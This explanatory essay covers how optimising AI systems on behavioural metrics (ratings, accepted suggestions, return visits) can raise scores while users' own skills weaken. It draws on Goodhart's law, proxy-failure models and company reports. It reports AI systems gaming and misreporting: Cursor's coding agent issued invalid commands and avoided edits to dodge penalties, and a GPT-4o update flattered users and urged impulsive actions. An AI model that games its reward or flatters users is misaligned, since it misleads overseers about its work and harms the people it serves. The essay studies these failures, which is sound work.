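# Optimising AI systems on behavioural metrics and the loss of the capacities measured

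## What is measured, what it stands for, and how the two come apart

Developers often build and tune AI systems to raise metrics such as approval ratings, accepted suggestions, finished tasks or test scores. They choose these metrics because they usually rise with something harder to observe, such as a user's skill or a model's grasp of a subject. But this tuning can raise the metric while the system takes over the work through which people build and maintain the skill. Social scientists described the general pattern in the 1970s, by which time psychologists had spent decades studying a related pattern in learning.

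Suppose a pupil has a sheet of twelve fraction problems, such as 5/6 − 1/3. On Monday she works alone and solves seven. On Tuesday she uses an AI assistant and solves eleven. Monday's score is decent evidence of what she can do, because she had no help, but Tuesday's score reflects her and the assistant together and doesn't show how much each contributed. She may have read the explanations and finally understood why the denominators have to match, or she may have only asked for the answers. To find out, her teacher would have to take the assistant away and set new problems, ideally some days later. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran that test on adults, without the delay, and found that those who had had help did worse than those who had worked alone throughout.

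### Terms and notation

A *behavioural metric* is a count or score of observable behaviour, such as problems solved or suggestions accepted. A *capacity* is what a person or a model can do reliably without the help or cues present during measurement, including later and in new cases. The metric is a *proxy* for the capacity, meaning a measurable quantity used in place of the thing one wants. *Practice* means doing the effortful parts of a task oneself, which builds and maintains a skill. *Assisted performance* is the quality of a person's work while AI help is available, and *unassisted performance* is its quality with the help removed.

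Some of these terms apply to trained models as well as to people. A model's score on a physics exam is a behavioural metric, while its ability to solve physics problems unlike those in the exam is a capacity.

Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, gives the main quantities letters. $Y$ is immediate output: the essay drafted, the code produced, the problem answered. $K$ is unassisted capability, which a tester measures with the tool removed and which includes retention over time and transfer to new problems. If $K_0$ is a person's capability before a period of using AI and $K_1$ her capability after it, then learning is the difference:

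$$\Delta K = K_1 - K_0$$

Under these definitions, the size of $Y$ does not constrain the sign of $\Delta K$. The pupil's $Y$ rose by four between Monday and Tuesday, but her $\Delta K$ could be positive, zero or negative.

Nobody observes $K$ directly. A teacher estimates it from a score on an unaided test, which is also a behavioural metric. The distinction between $Y$ and $K$ therefore depends on the conditions of measurement: who or what was helping, how long after the practice the test came, and whether the problems were new.

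Researchers also confuse what is measured with what it stands for. *The Wrong Test* (2026), an essay on how universities measure learning, discusses a meta-analysis in which Deng and colleagues pooled 69 experiments with ChatGPT and found that students using it had higher academic performance. Of the 51 studies behind that estimate, nine let students use ChatGPT during the assessment, 33 did not report whether they did, and nine clearly prohibited it. A reader can be confident that the scores reflect what students could do alone only in the nine studies that prohibited it. Usage records have the same gap on a larger scale. Fan points to the Anthropic Economic Index, a dataset built from more than four million conversations with an AI assistant, which covers tasks, patterns of interaction and outputs but does not include $K_0$ or $K_1$ for anyone.

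### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, argued that a statistical regularity is likely to break down once a government uses it "for control purposes". Most people know this idea, Goodhart's law, in the shorter wording that the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern used in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on auditing British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

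Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains that a statistical regularity can be real but depend on the institutional arrangements in force when someone collected the data, so it may fail when those arrangements change. For example, the link between solved problems and skill with fractions held in classrooms where pupils did their own sums, but it may not hold once an assistant does the sums for them. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, extend the idea to any system that someone optimises on a metric. Using the metric may improve the system at first, but further optimisation can become useless or harmful, and they distinguish several ways this can happen.

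The American psychologist Donald Campbell arrived at a similar law from evaluating social programmes. He argued that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the social processes it is meant to monitor. Applying this to schools in 1976, Campbell wrote that achievement tests may be valuable indicators "under conditions of normal teaching aimed at general competence", but that once test scores become the goal of teaching, they lose that value and distort the teaching.

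One of Campbell's cases was an experiment in Texarkana, where schools hired outside contractors to teach children who had fallen behind and paid them according to each pupil's gain in test scores. The contractors taught pupils the answers to specific questions on the final test. When an outside evaluator exposed this, the contractors pointed out that the agreed goal had been to raise scores on that one test.

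Goodhart's law describes how a measure becomes less reliable when people try to raise it. Campbell's law adds that these efforts can also damage what is being measured, which matters for AI assistance. Holding a thermometer against a lamp gives a false reading but doesn't change the patient's temperature. In Texarkana, memorising particular answers made the test scores misleading and also took up hours that could have been spent learning reading or arithmetic.

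### Performance and learning

Psychologists make a similar distinction between learning and performance in a single learner. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, define learning as the relatively permanent changes in behaviour or knowledge that support long-term retention and transfer. Retention is still having a skill after a delay, and transfer is being able to use it on unfamiliar problems. They define performance as the temporary fluctuation in behaviour or knowledge that an observer can measure during training or just after it. In Fan's notation, performance is $Y$ and learning is $\Delta K$.

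Either learning or performance can occur without the other. Researchers first found learning without visible performance in rats. In a 1930 experiment, Tolman and Honzik put rats in a maze every day for 17 days. One group found food at the end every time and steadily made fewer errors. Another group found nothing until day 11, and until then made as many errors as rats that never found food. After the food appeared, their errors fell almost immediately to about the first group's level. They had been learning the maze all along, but their behaviour had not shown it.

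The opposite case, good performance with little learning, is the one that bears on AI assistance. Rohrer and Taylor (2007), in *The Shuffling of Mathematics Practice Problems Boosts Learning*, taught students to calculate the volumes of several unusual solids. Some students finished all the problems on one solid before starting the next, while others practised the same kinds of problem shuffled together. The first group, who practised in blocks, solved more problems during practice. A week later, on new problems, the shuffled group got 63 per cent right and the blocked group 20 per cent. Someone comparing the methods by practice scores alone would have recommended blocked practice, even though students learned less from it.

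A likely reason is that a student in the middle of a block knows which formula applies before she has read the question, so she doesn't practise choosing a method, which the later test also requires. In *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way*, Bjork and Bjork (2011) give a more general account that distinguishes the *retrieval strength* of a memory, meaning how accessible it is right now, from its *storage strength*, meaning how firmly it is connected to everything else a person knows. Present performance depends entirely on retrieval strength, which recent exposure and surrounding cues can raise quickly. Storage strength slows forgetting and speeds relearning, but it builds fastest under different conditions. Going over something that is already fully accessible adds little to its storage strength.

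This is the reasoning behind *desirable difficulties*, conditions of practice that slow learners down and cause more errors at first but help them retain more. Examples include shuffling topics, spreading out sessions, varying the conditions of practice and testing oneself instead of rereading. Bjork and Bjork stress that these difficulties are desirable because they trigger the mental processes that support learning, and that they become undesirable if the learner lacks the background to respond to them. For example, a pupil who doesn't know what a denominator is gains nothing from attempting 5/6 − 1/3 without help.

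The same condition applies to what they call the generation effect, the long-term benefit of producing an answer over being shown it. On their account, a learner who looks up something she could have worked out gives up "a powerful learning opportunity". She loses much less if she could not have worked it out. The psychology therefore suggests that damage comes from help that replaces work the learner could have done, not from all help.

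These experiments predate chatbots, and most changed only the order or spacing of practice. In the volume experiment, students in the blocked group still solved every problem themselves. An assistant that gives students the answers takes away that work, so one would guess that its effect is larger, but this would have to be tested separately.

### How the measure can stay high while the capacity weakens

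With these pieces it is possible to set out the whole process in order.

1. A capacity produces a behaviour. Pupils who understand fractions solve fraction problems.
2. Someone measures the behaviour, because the capacity itself is out of sight.
3. A developer optimises a system to raise the measure.
4. The system supplies the behaviour itself. For a system that can already subtract fractions, the shortest route to more solved problems is to solve them.
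5. Practice falls, because the effortful part of the task is now done before the person gets to it.
6. The capacity weakens, or never forms, while the measure stays high.

The last step removes the usual warning. Normally, a pupil who is forgetting how to do fractions starts getting them wrong, and her falling score alerts the teacher. But if an assistant is still supplying the answers, $Y$ no longer depends much on $K$, and the loss can go unnoticed until the assistant is unavailable or gets a problem wrong.

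The chain can also break. Between steps 4 and 5, a person may still do the effortful part herself, by asking for a hint or having the assistant check an attempt she has already made. Between steps 5 and 6, she may lose only practice she no longer needed, or she may spend the saved time on something harder. In Fan's synthesis, the effects of AI assistance on unassisted capability range from clearly negative to clearly positive, and they vary with either the design of the help or how much of the thinking the person did. Fan claims only that existing measurement cannot determine whether AI has eroded skill formation across whole populations. The chain seems to warrant similar caution, because it describes a mechanism and each link needs checking in a given case.

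### Three kinds of loss

People often use the one word "deskilling" for three different outcomes.

Sometimes only the measure gets worse. An experienced accountant who lets an assistant draft her reports may be as good at accounting as before, so that $\Delta K$ is zero, but the reports no longer show how good she is. This harms whoever relied on them to judge her skill, such as an employer deciding on a promotion.

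*Failed skill formation* means that a person never acquires a skill because she delegated the work that would have taught it. Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025) call this "upskilling inhibition" in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, and worry about it mainly for trainees, who become competent by working through progressively harder cases under supervision. A review in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, summarised in Medical Brief's *AI threat of 'de-skilling' for medical trainees*, uses the term "never-skilled", and adds "mis-skilled" for trainees who pick up the AI's errors. Here $\Delta K$ is close to zero when it should have been well above zero. Tests before and after show no decline, so the loss appears only in comparison with similar people who did the work themselves.

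*Deskilling* proper is the decline of a skill that a person already had, so $\Delta K$ is negative. Natali and colleagues attribute it to reduced practice, as when a physician moves from making diagnoses to approving the ones a system proposes. Testing the same person twice can reveal it, but only if the first test takes place before the system is introduced.

A trainee who never learned to read a scan and a consultant who has forgotten how might get the same score today. If Bjork and Bjork are right that storage strength speeds relearning, the consultant will probably recover the skill with some practice, while the trainee has to learn it from the beginning.

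### Two optimisers

Step 3 of the chain mentions only the developer, who tunes the system, but the user also optimises whenever she picks what works best that day. In Fan's framework, the developer sets the condition under which help arrives (the interface, the defaults, and whether the system leads with an answer or a hint). The user then largely decides how the thinking is divided between her and the system. The developer's choice influences the user's but doesn't determine it, since a person can click through hints without thinking and can also check a ready-made answer carefully.

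Liu and colleagues describe current assistants as optimised for instant and complete responses, but their experiments measured how the help affected people, not how developers tune their products. In their second experiment, 61 per cent of the participants who had an assistant said they used it mainly to get answers directly, even though they were not paid per correct answer. Another 27 per cent said they used it for hints or clarification.

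Users who want to learn can still choose badly, because they can see $Y$ but have to guess at $\Delta K$. Bjork and Bjork report an experiment in which people studied paintings by twelve artists, with some artists' paintings grouped in blocks and the others' mixed together. Mixing left most people better at recognising each artist's style in new paintings, but when asked afterwards which method had taught them more, the majority picked blocking. A developer who tunes a system on users' choices and ratings at the moment of use is therefore collecting judgements based on the same $Y$, and optimising the system partly to satisfy users' mistakes about their own learning.

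## Why maximising a partial measure can drive out what it leaves out

If a developer tunes a system to raise $Y$ and ignores $K$, $K$ can fall a long way, because output and skill compete for the same hours and effort. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) call the general phenomenon *proxy failure* in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*. Their opening example is Hanoi in 1902, where French officials worried about plague paid a bounty for every rat's tail. People soon noticed live rats without tails, and some residents were breeding rats for the money. When the programme ended, the breeders released their rats and the rat population surged.

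John and colleagues use "proxy failure" for any divergence between a proxy and its goal. They argue that two conditions create pressure towards it: somebody rewards or selects on the basis of the proxy, and there are ways of producing the proxy that don't also produce the goal. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth uses the term more narrowly, for cases where maximising the proxy eventually makes things worse, and asks when this happens.

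### The model

Neth works with a model from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, which describes a person who gives a machine a goal but can't write down everything she cares about. It has these parts:

- A state of the world is a list of $n$ numbers, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_n)$, called features. Each feature has a lowest possible value $b_i$.
- True utility $u(s)$ is how good the state is, and depends on all $n$ features.
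- Proxy utility $\hat{u}(s)$ depends on only $k$ of them, with $k < n$. The others are *unmentioned features*.
- A cost function $c(s)$ represents limited resources. A state is feasible only if $c(s) \le 0$ and no feature is below its lowest value.
- An optimiser moves through feasible states towards one where proxy utility is as high as possible.

Each of the three functions is continuous and increases with each of its features. More of any feature is therefore better but also takes more resources, which forces trade-offs.

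Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimiser settles on a final state, every feature the proxy omits is at its lowest possible value there. If one of these features were still above its minimum, lowering it slightly would reduce the cost without changing proxy utility, leaving some room under the constraint. The optimiser could use that room to raise a feature that the proxy does depend on. The new state would be feasible and have higher proxy utility, so the earlier state was not the maximum.

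Optimisation can drive out a feature that the measure omits, even if the measure doesn't penalise it, as long as the feature uses up resources and adds nothing to the score.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they put only the first two in the proxy because the others are harder to measure. In the simulation, true utility rises for a while, levels off and then falls quickly. The same happens whichever two attributes the proxy includes, and true utility always ends up below its starting value.

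### A worked example

Neth gives an example with two features, happiness and beauty, but the arithmetic is the same if $x$ is finished work and $y$ is unaided skill. True utility is $x + y$, the proxy is $x$ alone, neither feature can go below zero, and the constraint is

$$2^x + 2^y \le 20$$

Each further point of either feature takes twice as many resources as the one before. The best feasible state splits resources equally between them, with $x = y \approx 3.32$ and a total of about 6.64.

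Take a skilled worker who starts at $(3, 3)$, with a total of 6. Her starting point uses up 16 of the 20 units, so there is some slack. The theorem doesn't say which path an optimiser takes, but suppose it uses the slack first and then starts trading skill for work:

| Stage | Finished work $x$ | Unaided skill $y$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Slack used up | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
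| Trading skill for work | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Trading skill for work | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The proxy rises at every stage, while the total rises and then falls. The last point of skill given up adds less than a tenth of a point of work.

A beginner who starts at $(2, 2)$ has a total of 4. She has more room to improve than the skilled worker, so her finished work can rise to 4 before her skill has to fall. She then follows the same path to the same end point, with no unaided skill and a total of about 4.25. The same optimisation has harmed the skilled worker and slightly helped the beginner, though the beginner would have done much better if it had stopped at $(4, 2)$.

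Her small gain also depends on counting work and skill equally. If a point of skill is worth more than about 1.12 points of work, she loses as well. In a classroom, where a completed worksheet has little value in itself, true utility might be $y$ alone, and both learners would then end with a true utility of zero. Neth shows that the theorem still applies when the proxy is only correlated with what matters and doesn't measure any part of it.

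An AI assistant also reduces the resources needed to finish work, which the example so far leaves out. Suppose it halves them, so that the constraint becomes $2^{x-1} + 2^y \le 20$. The skilled worker could now keep all her skill and raise $x$ to 4.58, for a total of 7.58. But if the optimiser maximises $x$, she ends at $(5.25, 0)$, for a total of 5.25, which is less than the 6 she had without the assistant. The harm here comes from maximising $x$ alone, since the assistant only made better states available.

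### When is the result worse than the starting point?

The theorem says that unmentioned features hit bottom, but as the beginner's case shows, this doesn't always leave someone worse off overall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose a condition under which it would, which Neth calls *Compactness*. For every number $v$, the set

$$\{s : u(s) \ge v \text{ and } c(s) \le 0\}$$

must be compact, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, if you keep moving in any direction, you eventually reach states that are either too costly or worse than $v$. The set ignores the lowest values $b_i$. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that Compactness holds exactly when, for any proxy that leaves something out and any level of true utility you name, maximising the proxy pushes true utility below that level, provided that some unmentioned feature can fall far enough.

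The first of Neth's two objections is that a lot depends on the proviso. The example above satisfies Compactness, yet the beginner gains because her skill can't fall below zero. If it could fall to −1, perhaps because she had picked up the assistant's errors as habits, her total would end at about 3.29 and she would lose too. So Compactness doesn't guarantee that maximising the proxy does harm when the floor is high.

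The other objection is that Compactness rules out any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get. Neth replaces $x + y$ with a function that ranks all the states in the same order but never falls below zero. Maximising $x$ leads to the same poor end point as before, but Compactness now fails. This seems a serious problem for Compactness, since losing a skill is usually a limited harm that people can still reasonably want to avoid.

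Neth suggests two replacements. One, *Minimal Balance*, requires that every feasible state with the highest true utility has at least one unmentioned feature above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then never reaches the best state. The example satisfies this condition because its best state includes 3.32 points of skill. But maximising the proxy can still improve on the present state, as it does for the beginner.

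*Actual Balance* is a stronger condition. It requires that some unmentioned feature starts above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting state. If this holds, maximising the proxy must eventually leave things worse than they were at the start. In the example, the best state with no skill has a total of 4.25, so Actual Balance holds for anyone who starts with some skill and a total above 4.25. The skilled worker meets this condition and the beginner doesn't. Applying Actual Balance only requires ranking states from better to worse, not assigning them numbers.

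Neth also defines two measures of the damage. *Actual proxy loss* is true utility at the start minus true utility at the end, which is 1.75 for the skilled worker and −0.25 for the beginner. *Ideal proxy loss* compares the end with the best feasible state, and is about 2.40 for both. The first comparison resembles the one needed to detect deskilling, and the second the one needed to detect failed skill formation. Ideal proxy loss also limits how much utility it is worth giving up to optimise the real goal. In this example, if finding out and maximising what really matters used up less than 2.40 in utility, it would be better than maximising $x$, even if maximising $x$ used up none.

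### When proxy failure does not occur

Sometimes the same state maximises both the proxy and true utility. Neth gives a case where two features require equal resources, but one adds twice as much to true utility and the proxy measures only that one. The best state puts all the resources into that feature, so nothing is lost by ignoring the other. A skill that nobody will need again might be like the ignored feature.

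Another possibility is that the measured and unmeasured features support each other. Economists had studied this question long before the AI researchers. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered a teacher who divides her effort between basic skills, which tests measure, and higher-order thinking, which they don't. If she is to put some effort into both, it makes sense to pay her for test results only when

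$$B_1 > B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

$B_1$ and $B_2$ are the marginal values of effort on tested and untested skills. $C_{12}$ is how much effort on one raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and $C_{22}$ is how quickly the marginal cost of untested effort rises. When the two kinds of effort compete, $C_{12}$ is positive, and the case for paying for test results weakens or disappears. When they are complements, $C_{12}$ is negative, so the condition always holds and paying for test results increases both. A tutoring program that counted only problems the pupil had explained in her own words might make them complements, whereas counting correct answers from any source would not.

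A system may also give some weight to what its designer really wants. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's approach to AI systems. They suppose that a fraction $\lambda$ of a system's behaviour follows its evaluation and the rest follows the designer's true objective. If the designer gives an unmeasured quality the weight $w_i$, the system acts as if the weight were $(1-\lambda)w_i$. It puts too little effort into that quality but need not abandon it. The shortfall is smaller when effort on measured qualities also improves the unmeasured one.

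Finally, the optimisation may stop in time. In the table above, stopping when the slack runs out would leave the skilled worker better off than at the start. Neth considers a policy of optimising a proxy until true utility starts to fall, then stopping to find a better proxy. The fall is hard to notice because the effects may be delayed and nobody measures the feature that is shrinking. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a proxy is safe if the optimiser holds every unmentioned feature constant, but Neth points out that this is hard to do for features one can't measure.

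### Four variants of Goodhart's law

The model describes one mechanism, competition for resources. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which optimisation can break the link between a measure and a goal, and these need different remedies.

The **regressional** form of Goodhart's law arises because selecting for a high score also selects for luck. Suppose a company tries fifty versions of an AI tutor and keeps the one whose pupils do best on a short quiz. The winner is probably good, but part of its lead is chance, so its pupils will have learned less than the quiz suggests. This is often harmless. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, write the measure as $M = G + \xi$, the goal plus an error. If the two are independent and normally distributed around zero, and $G$ has twice the variance of $\xi$, then among cases with $M$ above a very high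 cutoff, $G$ averages about two-thirds of the cutoff. A stricter cutoff therefore still selects for more of the goal. But they also construct a case in which extreme errors are common and the largest ones tend to accompany the lowest values of $G$. In that case, selecting for high $M$ drives the goal towards its minimum. AI assistance could resemble this if it raises scores most for the people who learn least.

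In the **extremal** case, a relationship that holds over the ordinary range may not hold at the extremes. Suppose that among programmers who accept 10 to 30 per cent of an assistant's suggestions, those who accept more tend to understand the code better, because they make more sensible requests. If a developer tunes the assistant until people accept 95 per cent, acceptance is outside that range, and programmers who accept nearly everything may have stopped reading the suggestions.

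In the **causal** case, someone intervenes and changes how the measure is produced. A teacher who alters her pupils' marks raises the measure without affecting their learning. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe interventions on a step between the goal and the measure. When a pupil works on fractions, for example, her understanding produces her working, and her working produces a correct answer. If an assistant supplies the working, the answer is correct whether or not she understands.

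**Adversarial.** Other people respond to the measure with their own aims, as the contractors in Texarkana and the rat breeders in Hanoi did. A recent case is *tokenmaxxing*, which *What is Tokenmaxxing* (Mousicos, 2026) describes as employees maximising their use of AI to impress managers and co-workers. (Tokens are the small pieces of text by which companies meter AI use.) *当Token成为绩效，员工被赶进新赛马场* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that Amazon ranked staff by their activity on its AI platform, and that staff soon found they could climb the ranking by running useless tasks. Amazon shut the leaderboard down over the practice, according to Human Resources Director's *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (2026).

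All four variants can occur together, but the causal one best fits the displacement of skill because it doesn't depend on luck, extreme scores or a pupil trying to deceive anyone. When an assistant supplies the working for even one ordinary problem, it raises the pupil's score without drawing on the pupil's skill. A longer quiz reduces the regressional problem by averaging out luck, but it doesn't fix the causal problem if the assistant is available throughout, because the assistant can answer the extra questions too.

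On its own, though, the causal variant explains only why the score stops reflecting skill. Manheim and Garrabrant note that intervening on an intermediate step may not affect the goal at all. The rest of the explanation is competition for resources. John and colleagues combine the two in a diagram with three kinds of action: those that serve only the goal, those that serve both the goal and the proxy, and those that serve only the proxy. For the pupil, these might be puzzling over an idea that won't be on the worksheet, solving the worksheet herself, and asking for the answers. Rewarding the proxy is meant to encourage her to solve the worksheet, but asking for the answers takes less effort. If she does that instead of the other two, she loses the practice and her score no longer reflects her skill.

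### What the model leaves out

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, skill is a quantity that an optimiser can trade for finished work. A feasible state with $y = 3$ is as easy to reach from $y = 0$ as from $y = 2.9$. Real skills take time to build and usually fade gradually when people stop using them, but the model includes no learning or decay. As Neth emphasises, its results concern only the long run, so they don't show whether a skilled worker would lose her three points in a month or in twenty years.

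Real skill also affects what a person can produce later. Someone who understands her work can check an assistant's output and take on harder tasks, so today's $y$ partly determines which values of $x$ are feasible next year. Holmstrom and Milgrom come closer to this when they treat the unmeasured part of a job as the change in the value of an asset, such as a machine that a worker on piece rates may neglect. A worker's own skill is arguably such an asset. But their worker chooses how to divide her effort only once, and Wang and Huang's analysis also covers a single period.

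These omissions matter most for the beginner. A trainee at $y = 2$ would usually improve over years of practice, but the model leaves out the skill she would have gained. She comes out slightly better off in the example because she had only two points of skill to lose. The result is probably more reliable for an experienced worker, who already has most of the skill at stake. Even for her, though, it leaves out how a weaker skill can lead to more delegation and then to less practice. Including that effect would require a model in which skill changes over time.

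## What the signals used to train AI products reward

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's results hold for any proxy that leaves something out. In AI products, the proxies include users' thumbs-up ratings, the suggestions they accept and the rate at which they return. Several companies have described how they train on these signals or use them to choose between versions of a product. Their accounts show what raises each score and whether a user's own skill affects it.

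### From a click to a changed model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates the models behind ChatGPT. The company starts with a model already trained on a large body of text, trains it on examples of ideal responses, and then applies reinforcement learning. In this last stage, the model writes responses to a prompt, and OpenAI scores them using reward signals and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The signals OpenAI chooses and the weight it gives each shape how the finished model behaves.

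People can't rate every response the model writes during training, so developers often train a second model to predict their ratings. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta does this for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators compare two responses to the same conversation and pick the more engaging one. Meta then fits a *preference model*, which gives each response a score $r$ and predicts people's choices from the difference between two scores:

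$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If response A scores one point more than response B, the preference model predicts that people will choose A about 73 per cent of the time, and about 88 per cent of the time if the lead is two points. Once Meta has fitted the model to enough choices, the model can score responses that no person has seen. These scores become the main reward for training the chat model.

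Meta also trained models to predict what users would do next, such as whether they would send another message within ten minutes or react with a thumbs-up. Nie and colleagues found this behavioural data noisy. They used only those two predictions, to help select training examples, and relied mainly on the annotators' choices.

A signal can also influence a product without being used in training. In an *A/B test*, a company gives different versions to randomly chosen groups of users and releases the version that does best. If the company judges the versions by return visits, it is selecting for return visits, even if nobody trained the model to increase them.

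### Ratings and the GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning inclined to flatter people and agree with them when it shouldn't. According to OpenAI, the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

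Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially assessed that each change had seemed beneficial on its own, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company's first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the problem to focusing "too much on short-term feedback". *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI's account does not compare the update with a version that lacked only the new reward, so it is hard to tell how much of the change in behaviour came from the ratings.

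OpenAI also relied on user signals when it decided whether to release the update. Staff had narrowed many candidates to a handful and tested these on some users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people preferred the responses of one version, called HH internally, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that HH seemed off and too eager to keep conversations going. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The company went with the users' response, and later called this "the wrong call".

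OpenAI was able to correct the mistake within days because many users noticed the flattery and complained. Users would be less likely to notice and complain if an update caused them to learn less.

Not everyone disliked the flattery. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the version the company restored was also too sycophantic. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, it said that 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT users still used the model every day. Some of them objected, partly because they found its successor cold (Fortune, 2026).

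People's preference for agreeable responses varies between datasets, so this episode does not show that every model trained on human choices will become a flatterer. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three public collections of human choices between responses. An automated grader judged how agreeable each response was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare models, people chose the more agreeable response in 28.4 per cent of pairs and the less agreeable one in 19.8 per cent, a gap of 8.6 points. The two responses were equally agreeable in the remaining pairs. The gap was 10.6 points in a dataset from Anthropic, the company that makes the assistant Claude, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which includes annotators from five countries. It was often largest where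 agreement was appropriate, as when a user had stated a correct fact.

The datasets differed most on claims that needed correction. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The effect of training on ratings therefore seems to depend on who gives them and what they are asked to judge. Sycophancy also has other sources. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points, without further training.

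### Accepted suggestions

When users accept a suggestion, they use it rather than just give an opinion of it, as they would in a rating. The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next change and shows it for her to accept with a single key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) explains how the company trains Tab directly on acceptances, without a separate preference model.

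Their simplified example gives a reward of 0.75 for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one that she rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If she would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing it is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1 - p) = p - 0.25$$

Showing a suggestion increases the expected reward only if $p$, its chance of acceptance, is above 25 per cent. The average reward is 0.35 for a suggestion with a 60 per cent chance of acceptance and -0.15 for one with a 10 per cent chance. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and takes account of the suggestion's size. Without an adjustment for size, an accepted closing bracket would receive the same reward as an accepted function.

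The training method needs data from the version of the model it is improving, so Cursor releases a new version, collects users' responses and updates the model again. Each round took one and a half to two hours. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, so there was plenty of data.

The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives about 1.01, so if programmers worked the same amount with both models, they accepted about as many suggestions as before. In this case, optimising for acceptance mainly removed suggestions that programmers didn't want, and the figures don't show that it moved more of the work to the AI.

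An accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75 whether or not the programmer understands the code. An experienced programmer may accept a suggestion because it matches what she was about to type, which saves her only some typing. A beginner may accept it because it looks plausible, and miss the chance to work out the next line herself.

Cursor has since applied the approach to a coding agent, which edits files and runs commands for a user. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes turning users' responses into rewards and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, the agent's edits were 2.28 per cent more likely to remain in the user's code, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies. Whether an edit survives is a better sign of its quality than whether someone accepted it at first glance, but it is little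 evidence of whether the user could have made the edit herself.

The company also found two cases in which the agent's score rose for the wrong reasons. Cursor initially discarded examples in which the agent issued an invalid command, so the agent began issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a penalty. Later it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the agent was editing less and changed the reward.

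Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with when the rewards come from real users, who are trying to get something done and will object if it doesn't happen. This is a good argument about broken commands but a weaker one about loss of skill, since a user who gets working code has no reason to object.

### Return visits

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) rejected time spent and clicks as measures of success. The company said it cared more about whether people left the product having done what they came for, and that less time in the product was often a sign that it had worked. It also paid attention to whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, because it said this shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

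A higher return rate could go with either more learning or less, since people come back to an assistant partly because it's useful, whether they learn a lot from it or nothing. A pupil who has learned to subtract fractions won't need the assistant for the next fractions worksheet, though she may return for help with algebra. A pupil who only copied the answers will probably be back as soon as the teacher sets more fractions.

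Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT, which some staff found controversial. By April 2025 the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure. That October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told employees that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year. These reports show that OpenAI wanted people to return and looked at return visits when comparing versions, but they don't establish that it used return visits as a reward in training.

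Meta has been more explicit. Nie and colleagues write that their models "are optimized directly for product engagement metrics", by which they mean aggregate measures of how much people use the product. After the public launch in July 2024, Meta tested eight successive models for seven days each, and seven increased both the breadth and depth of engagement. The largest gains were 8.8 per cent in breadth and 19.4 per cent in depth.

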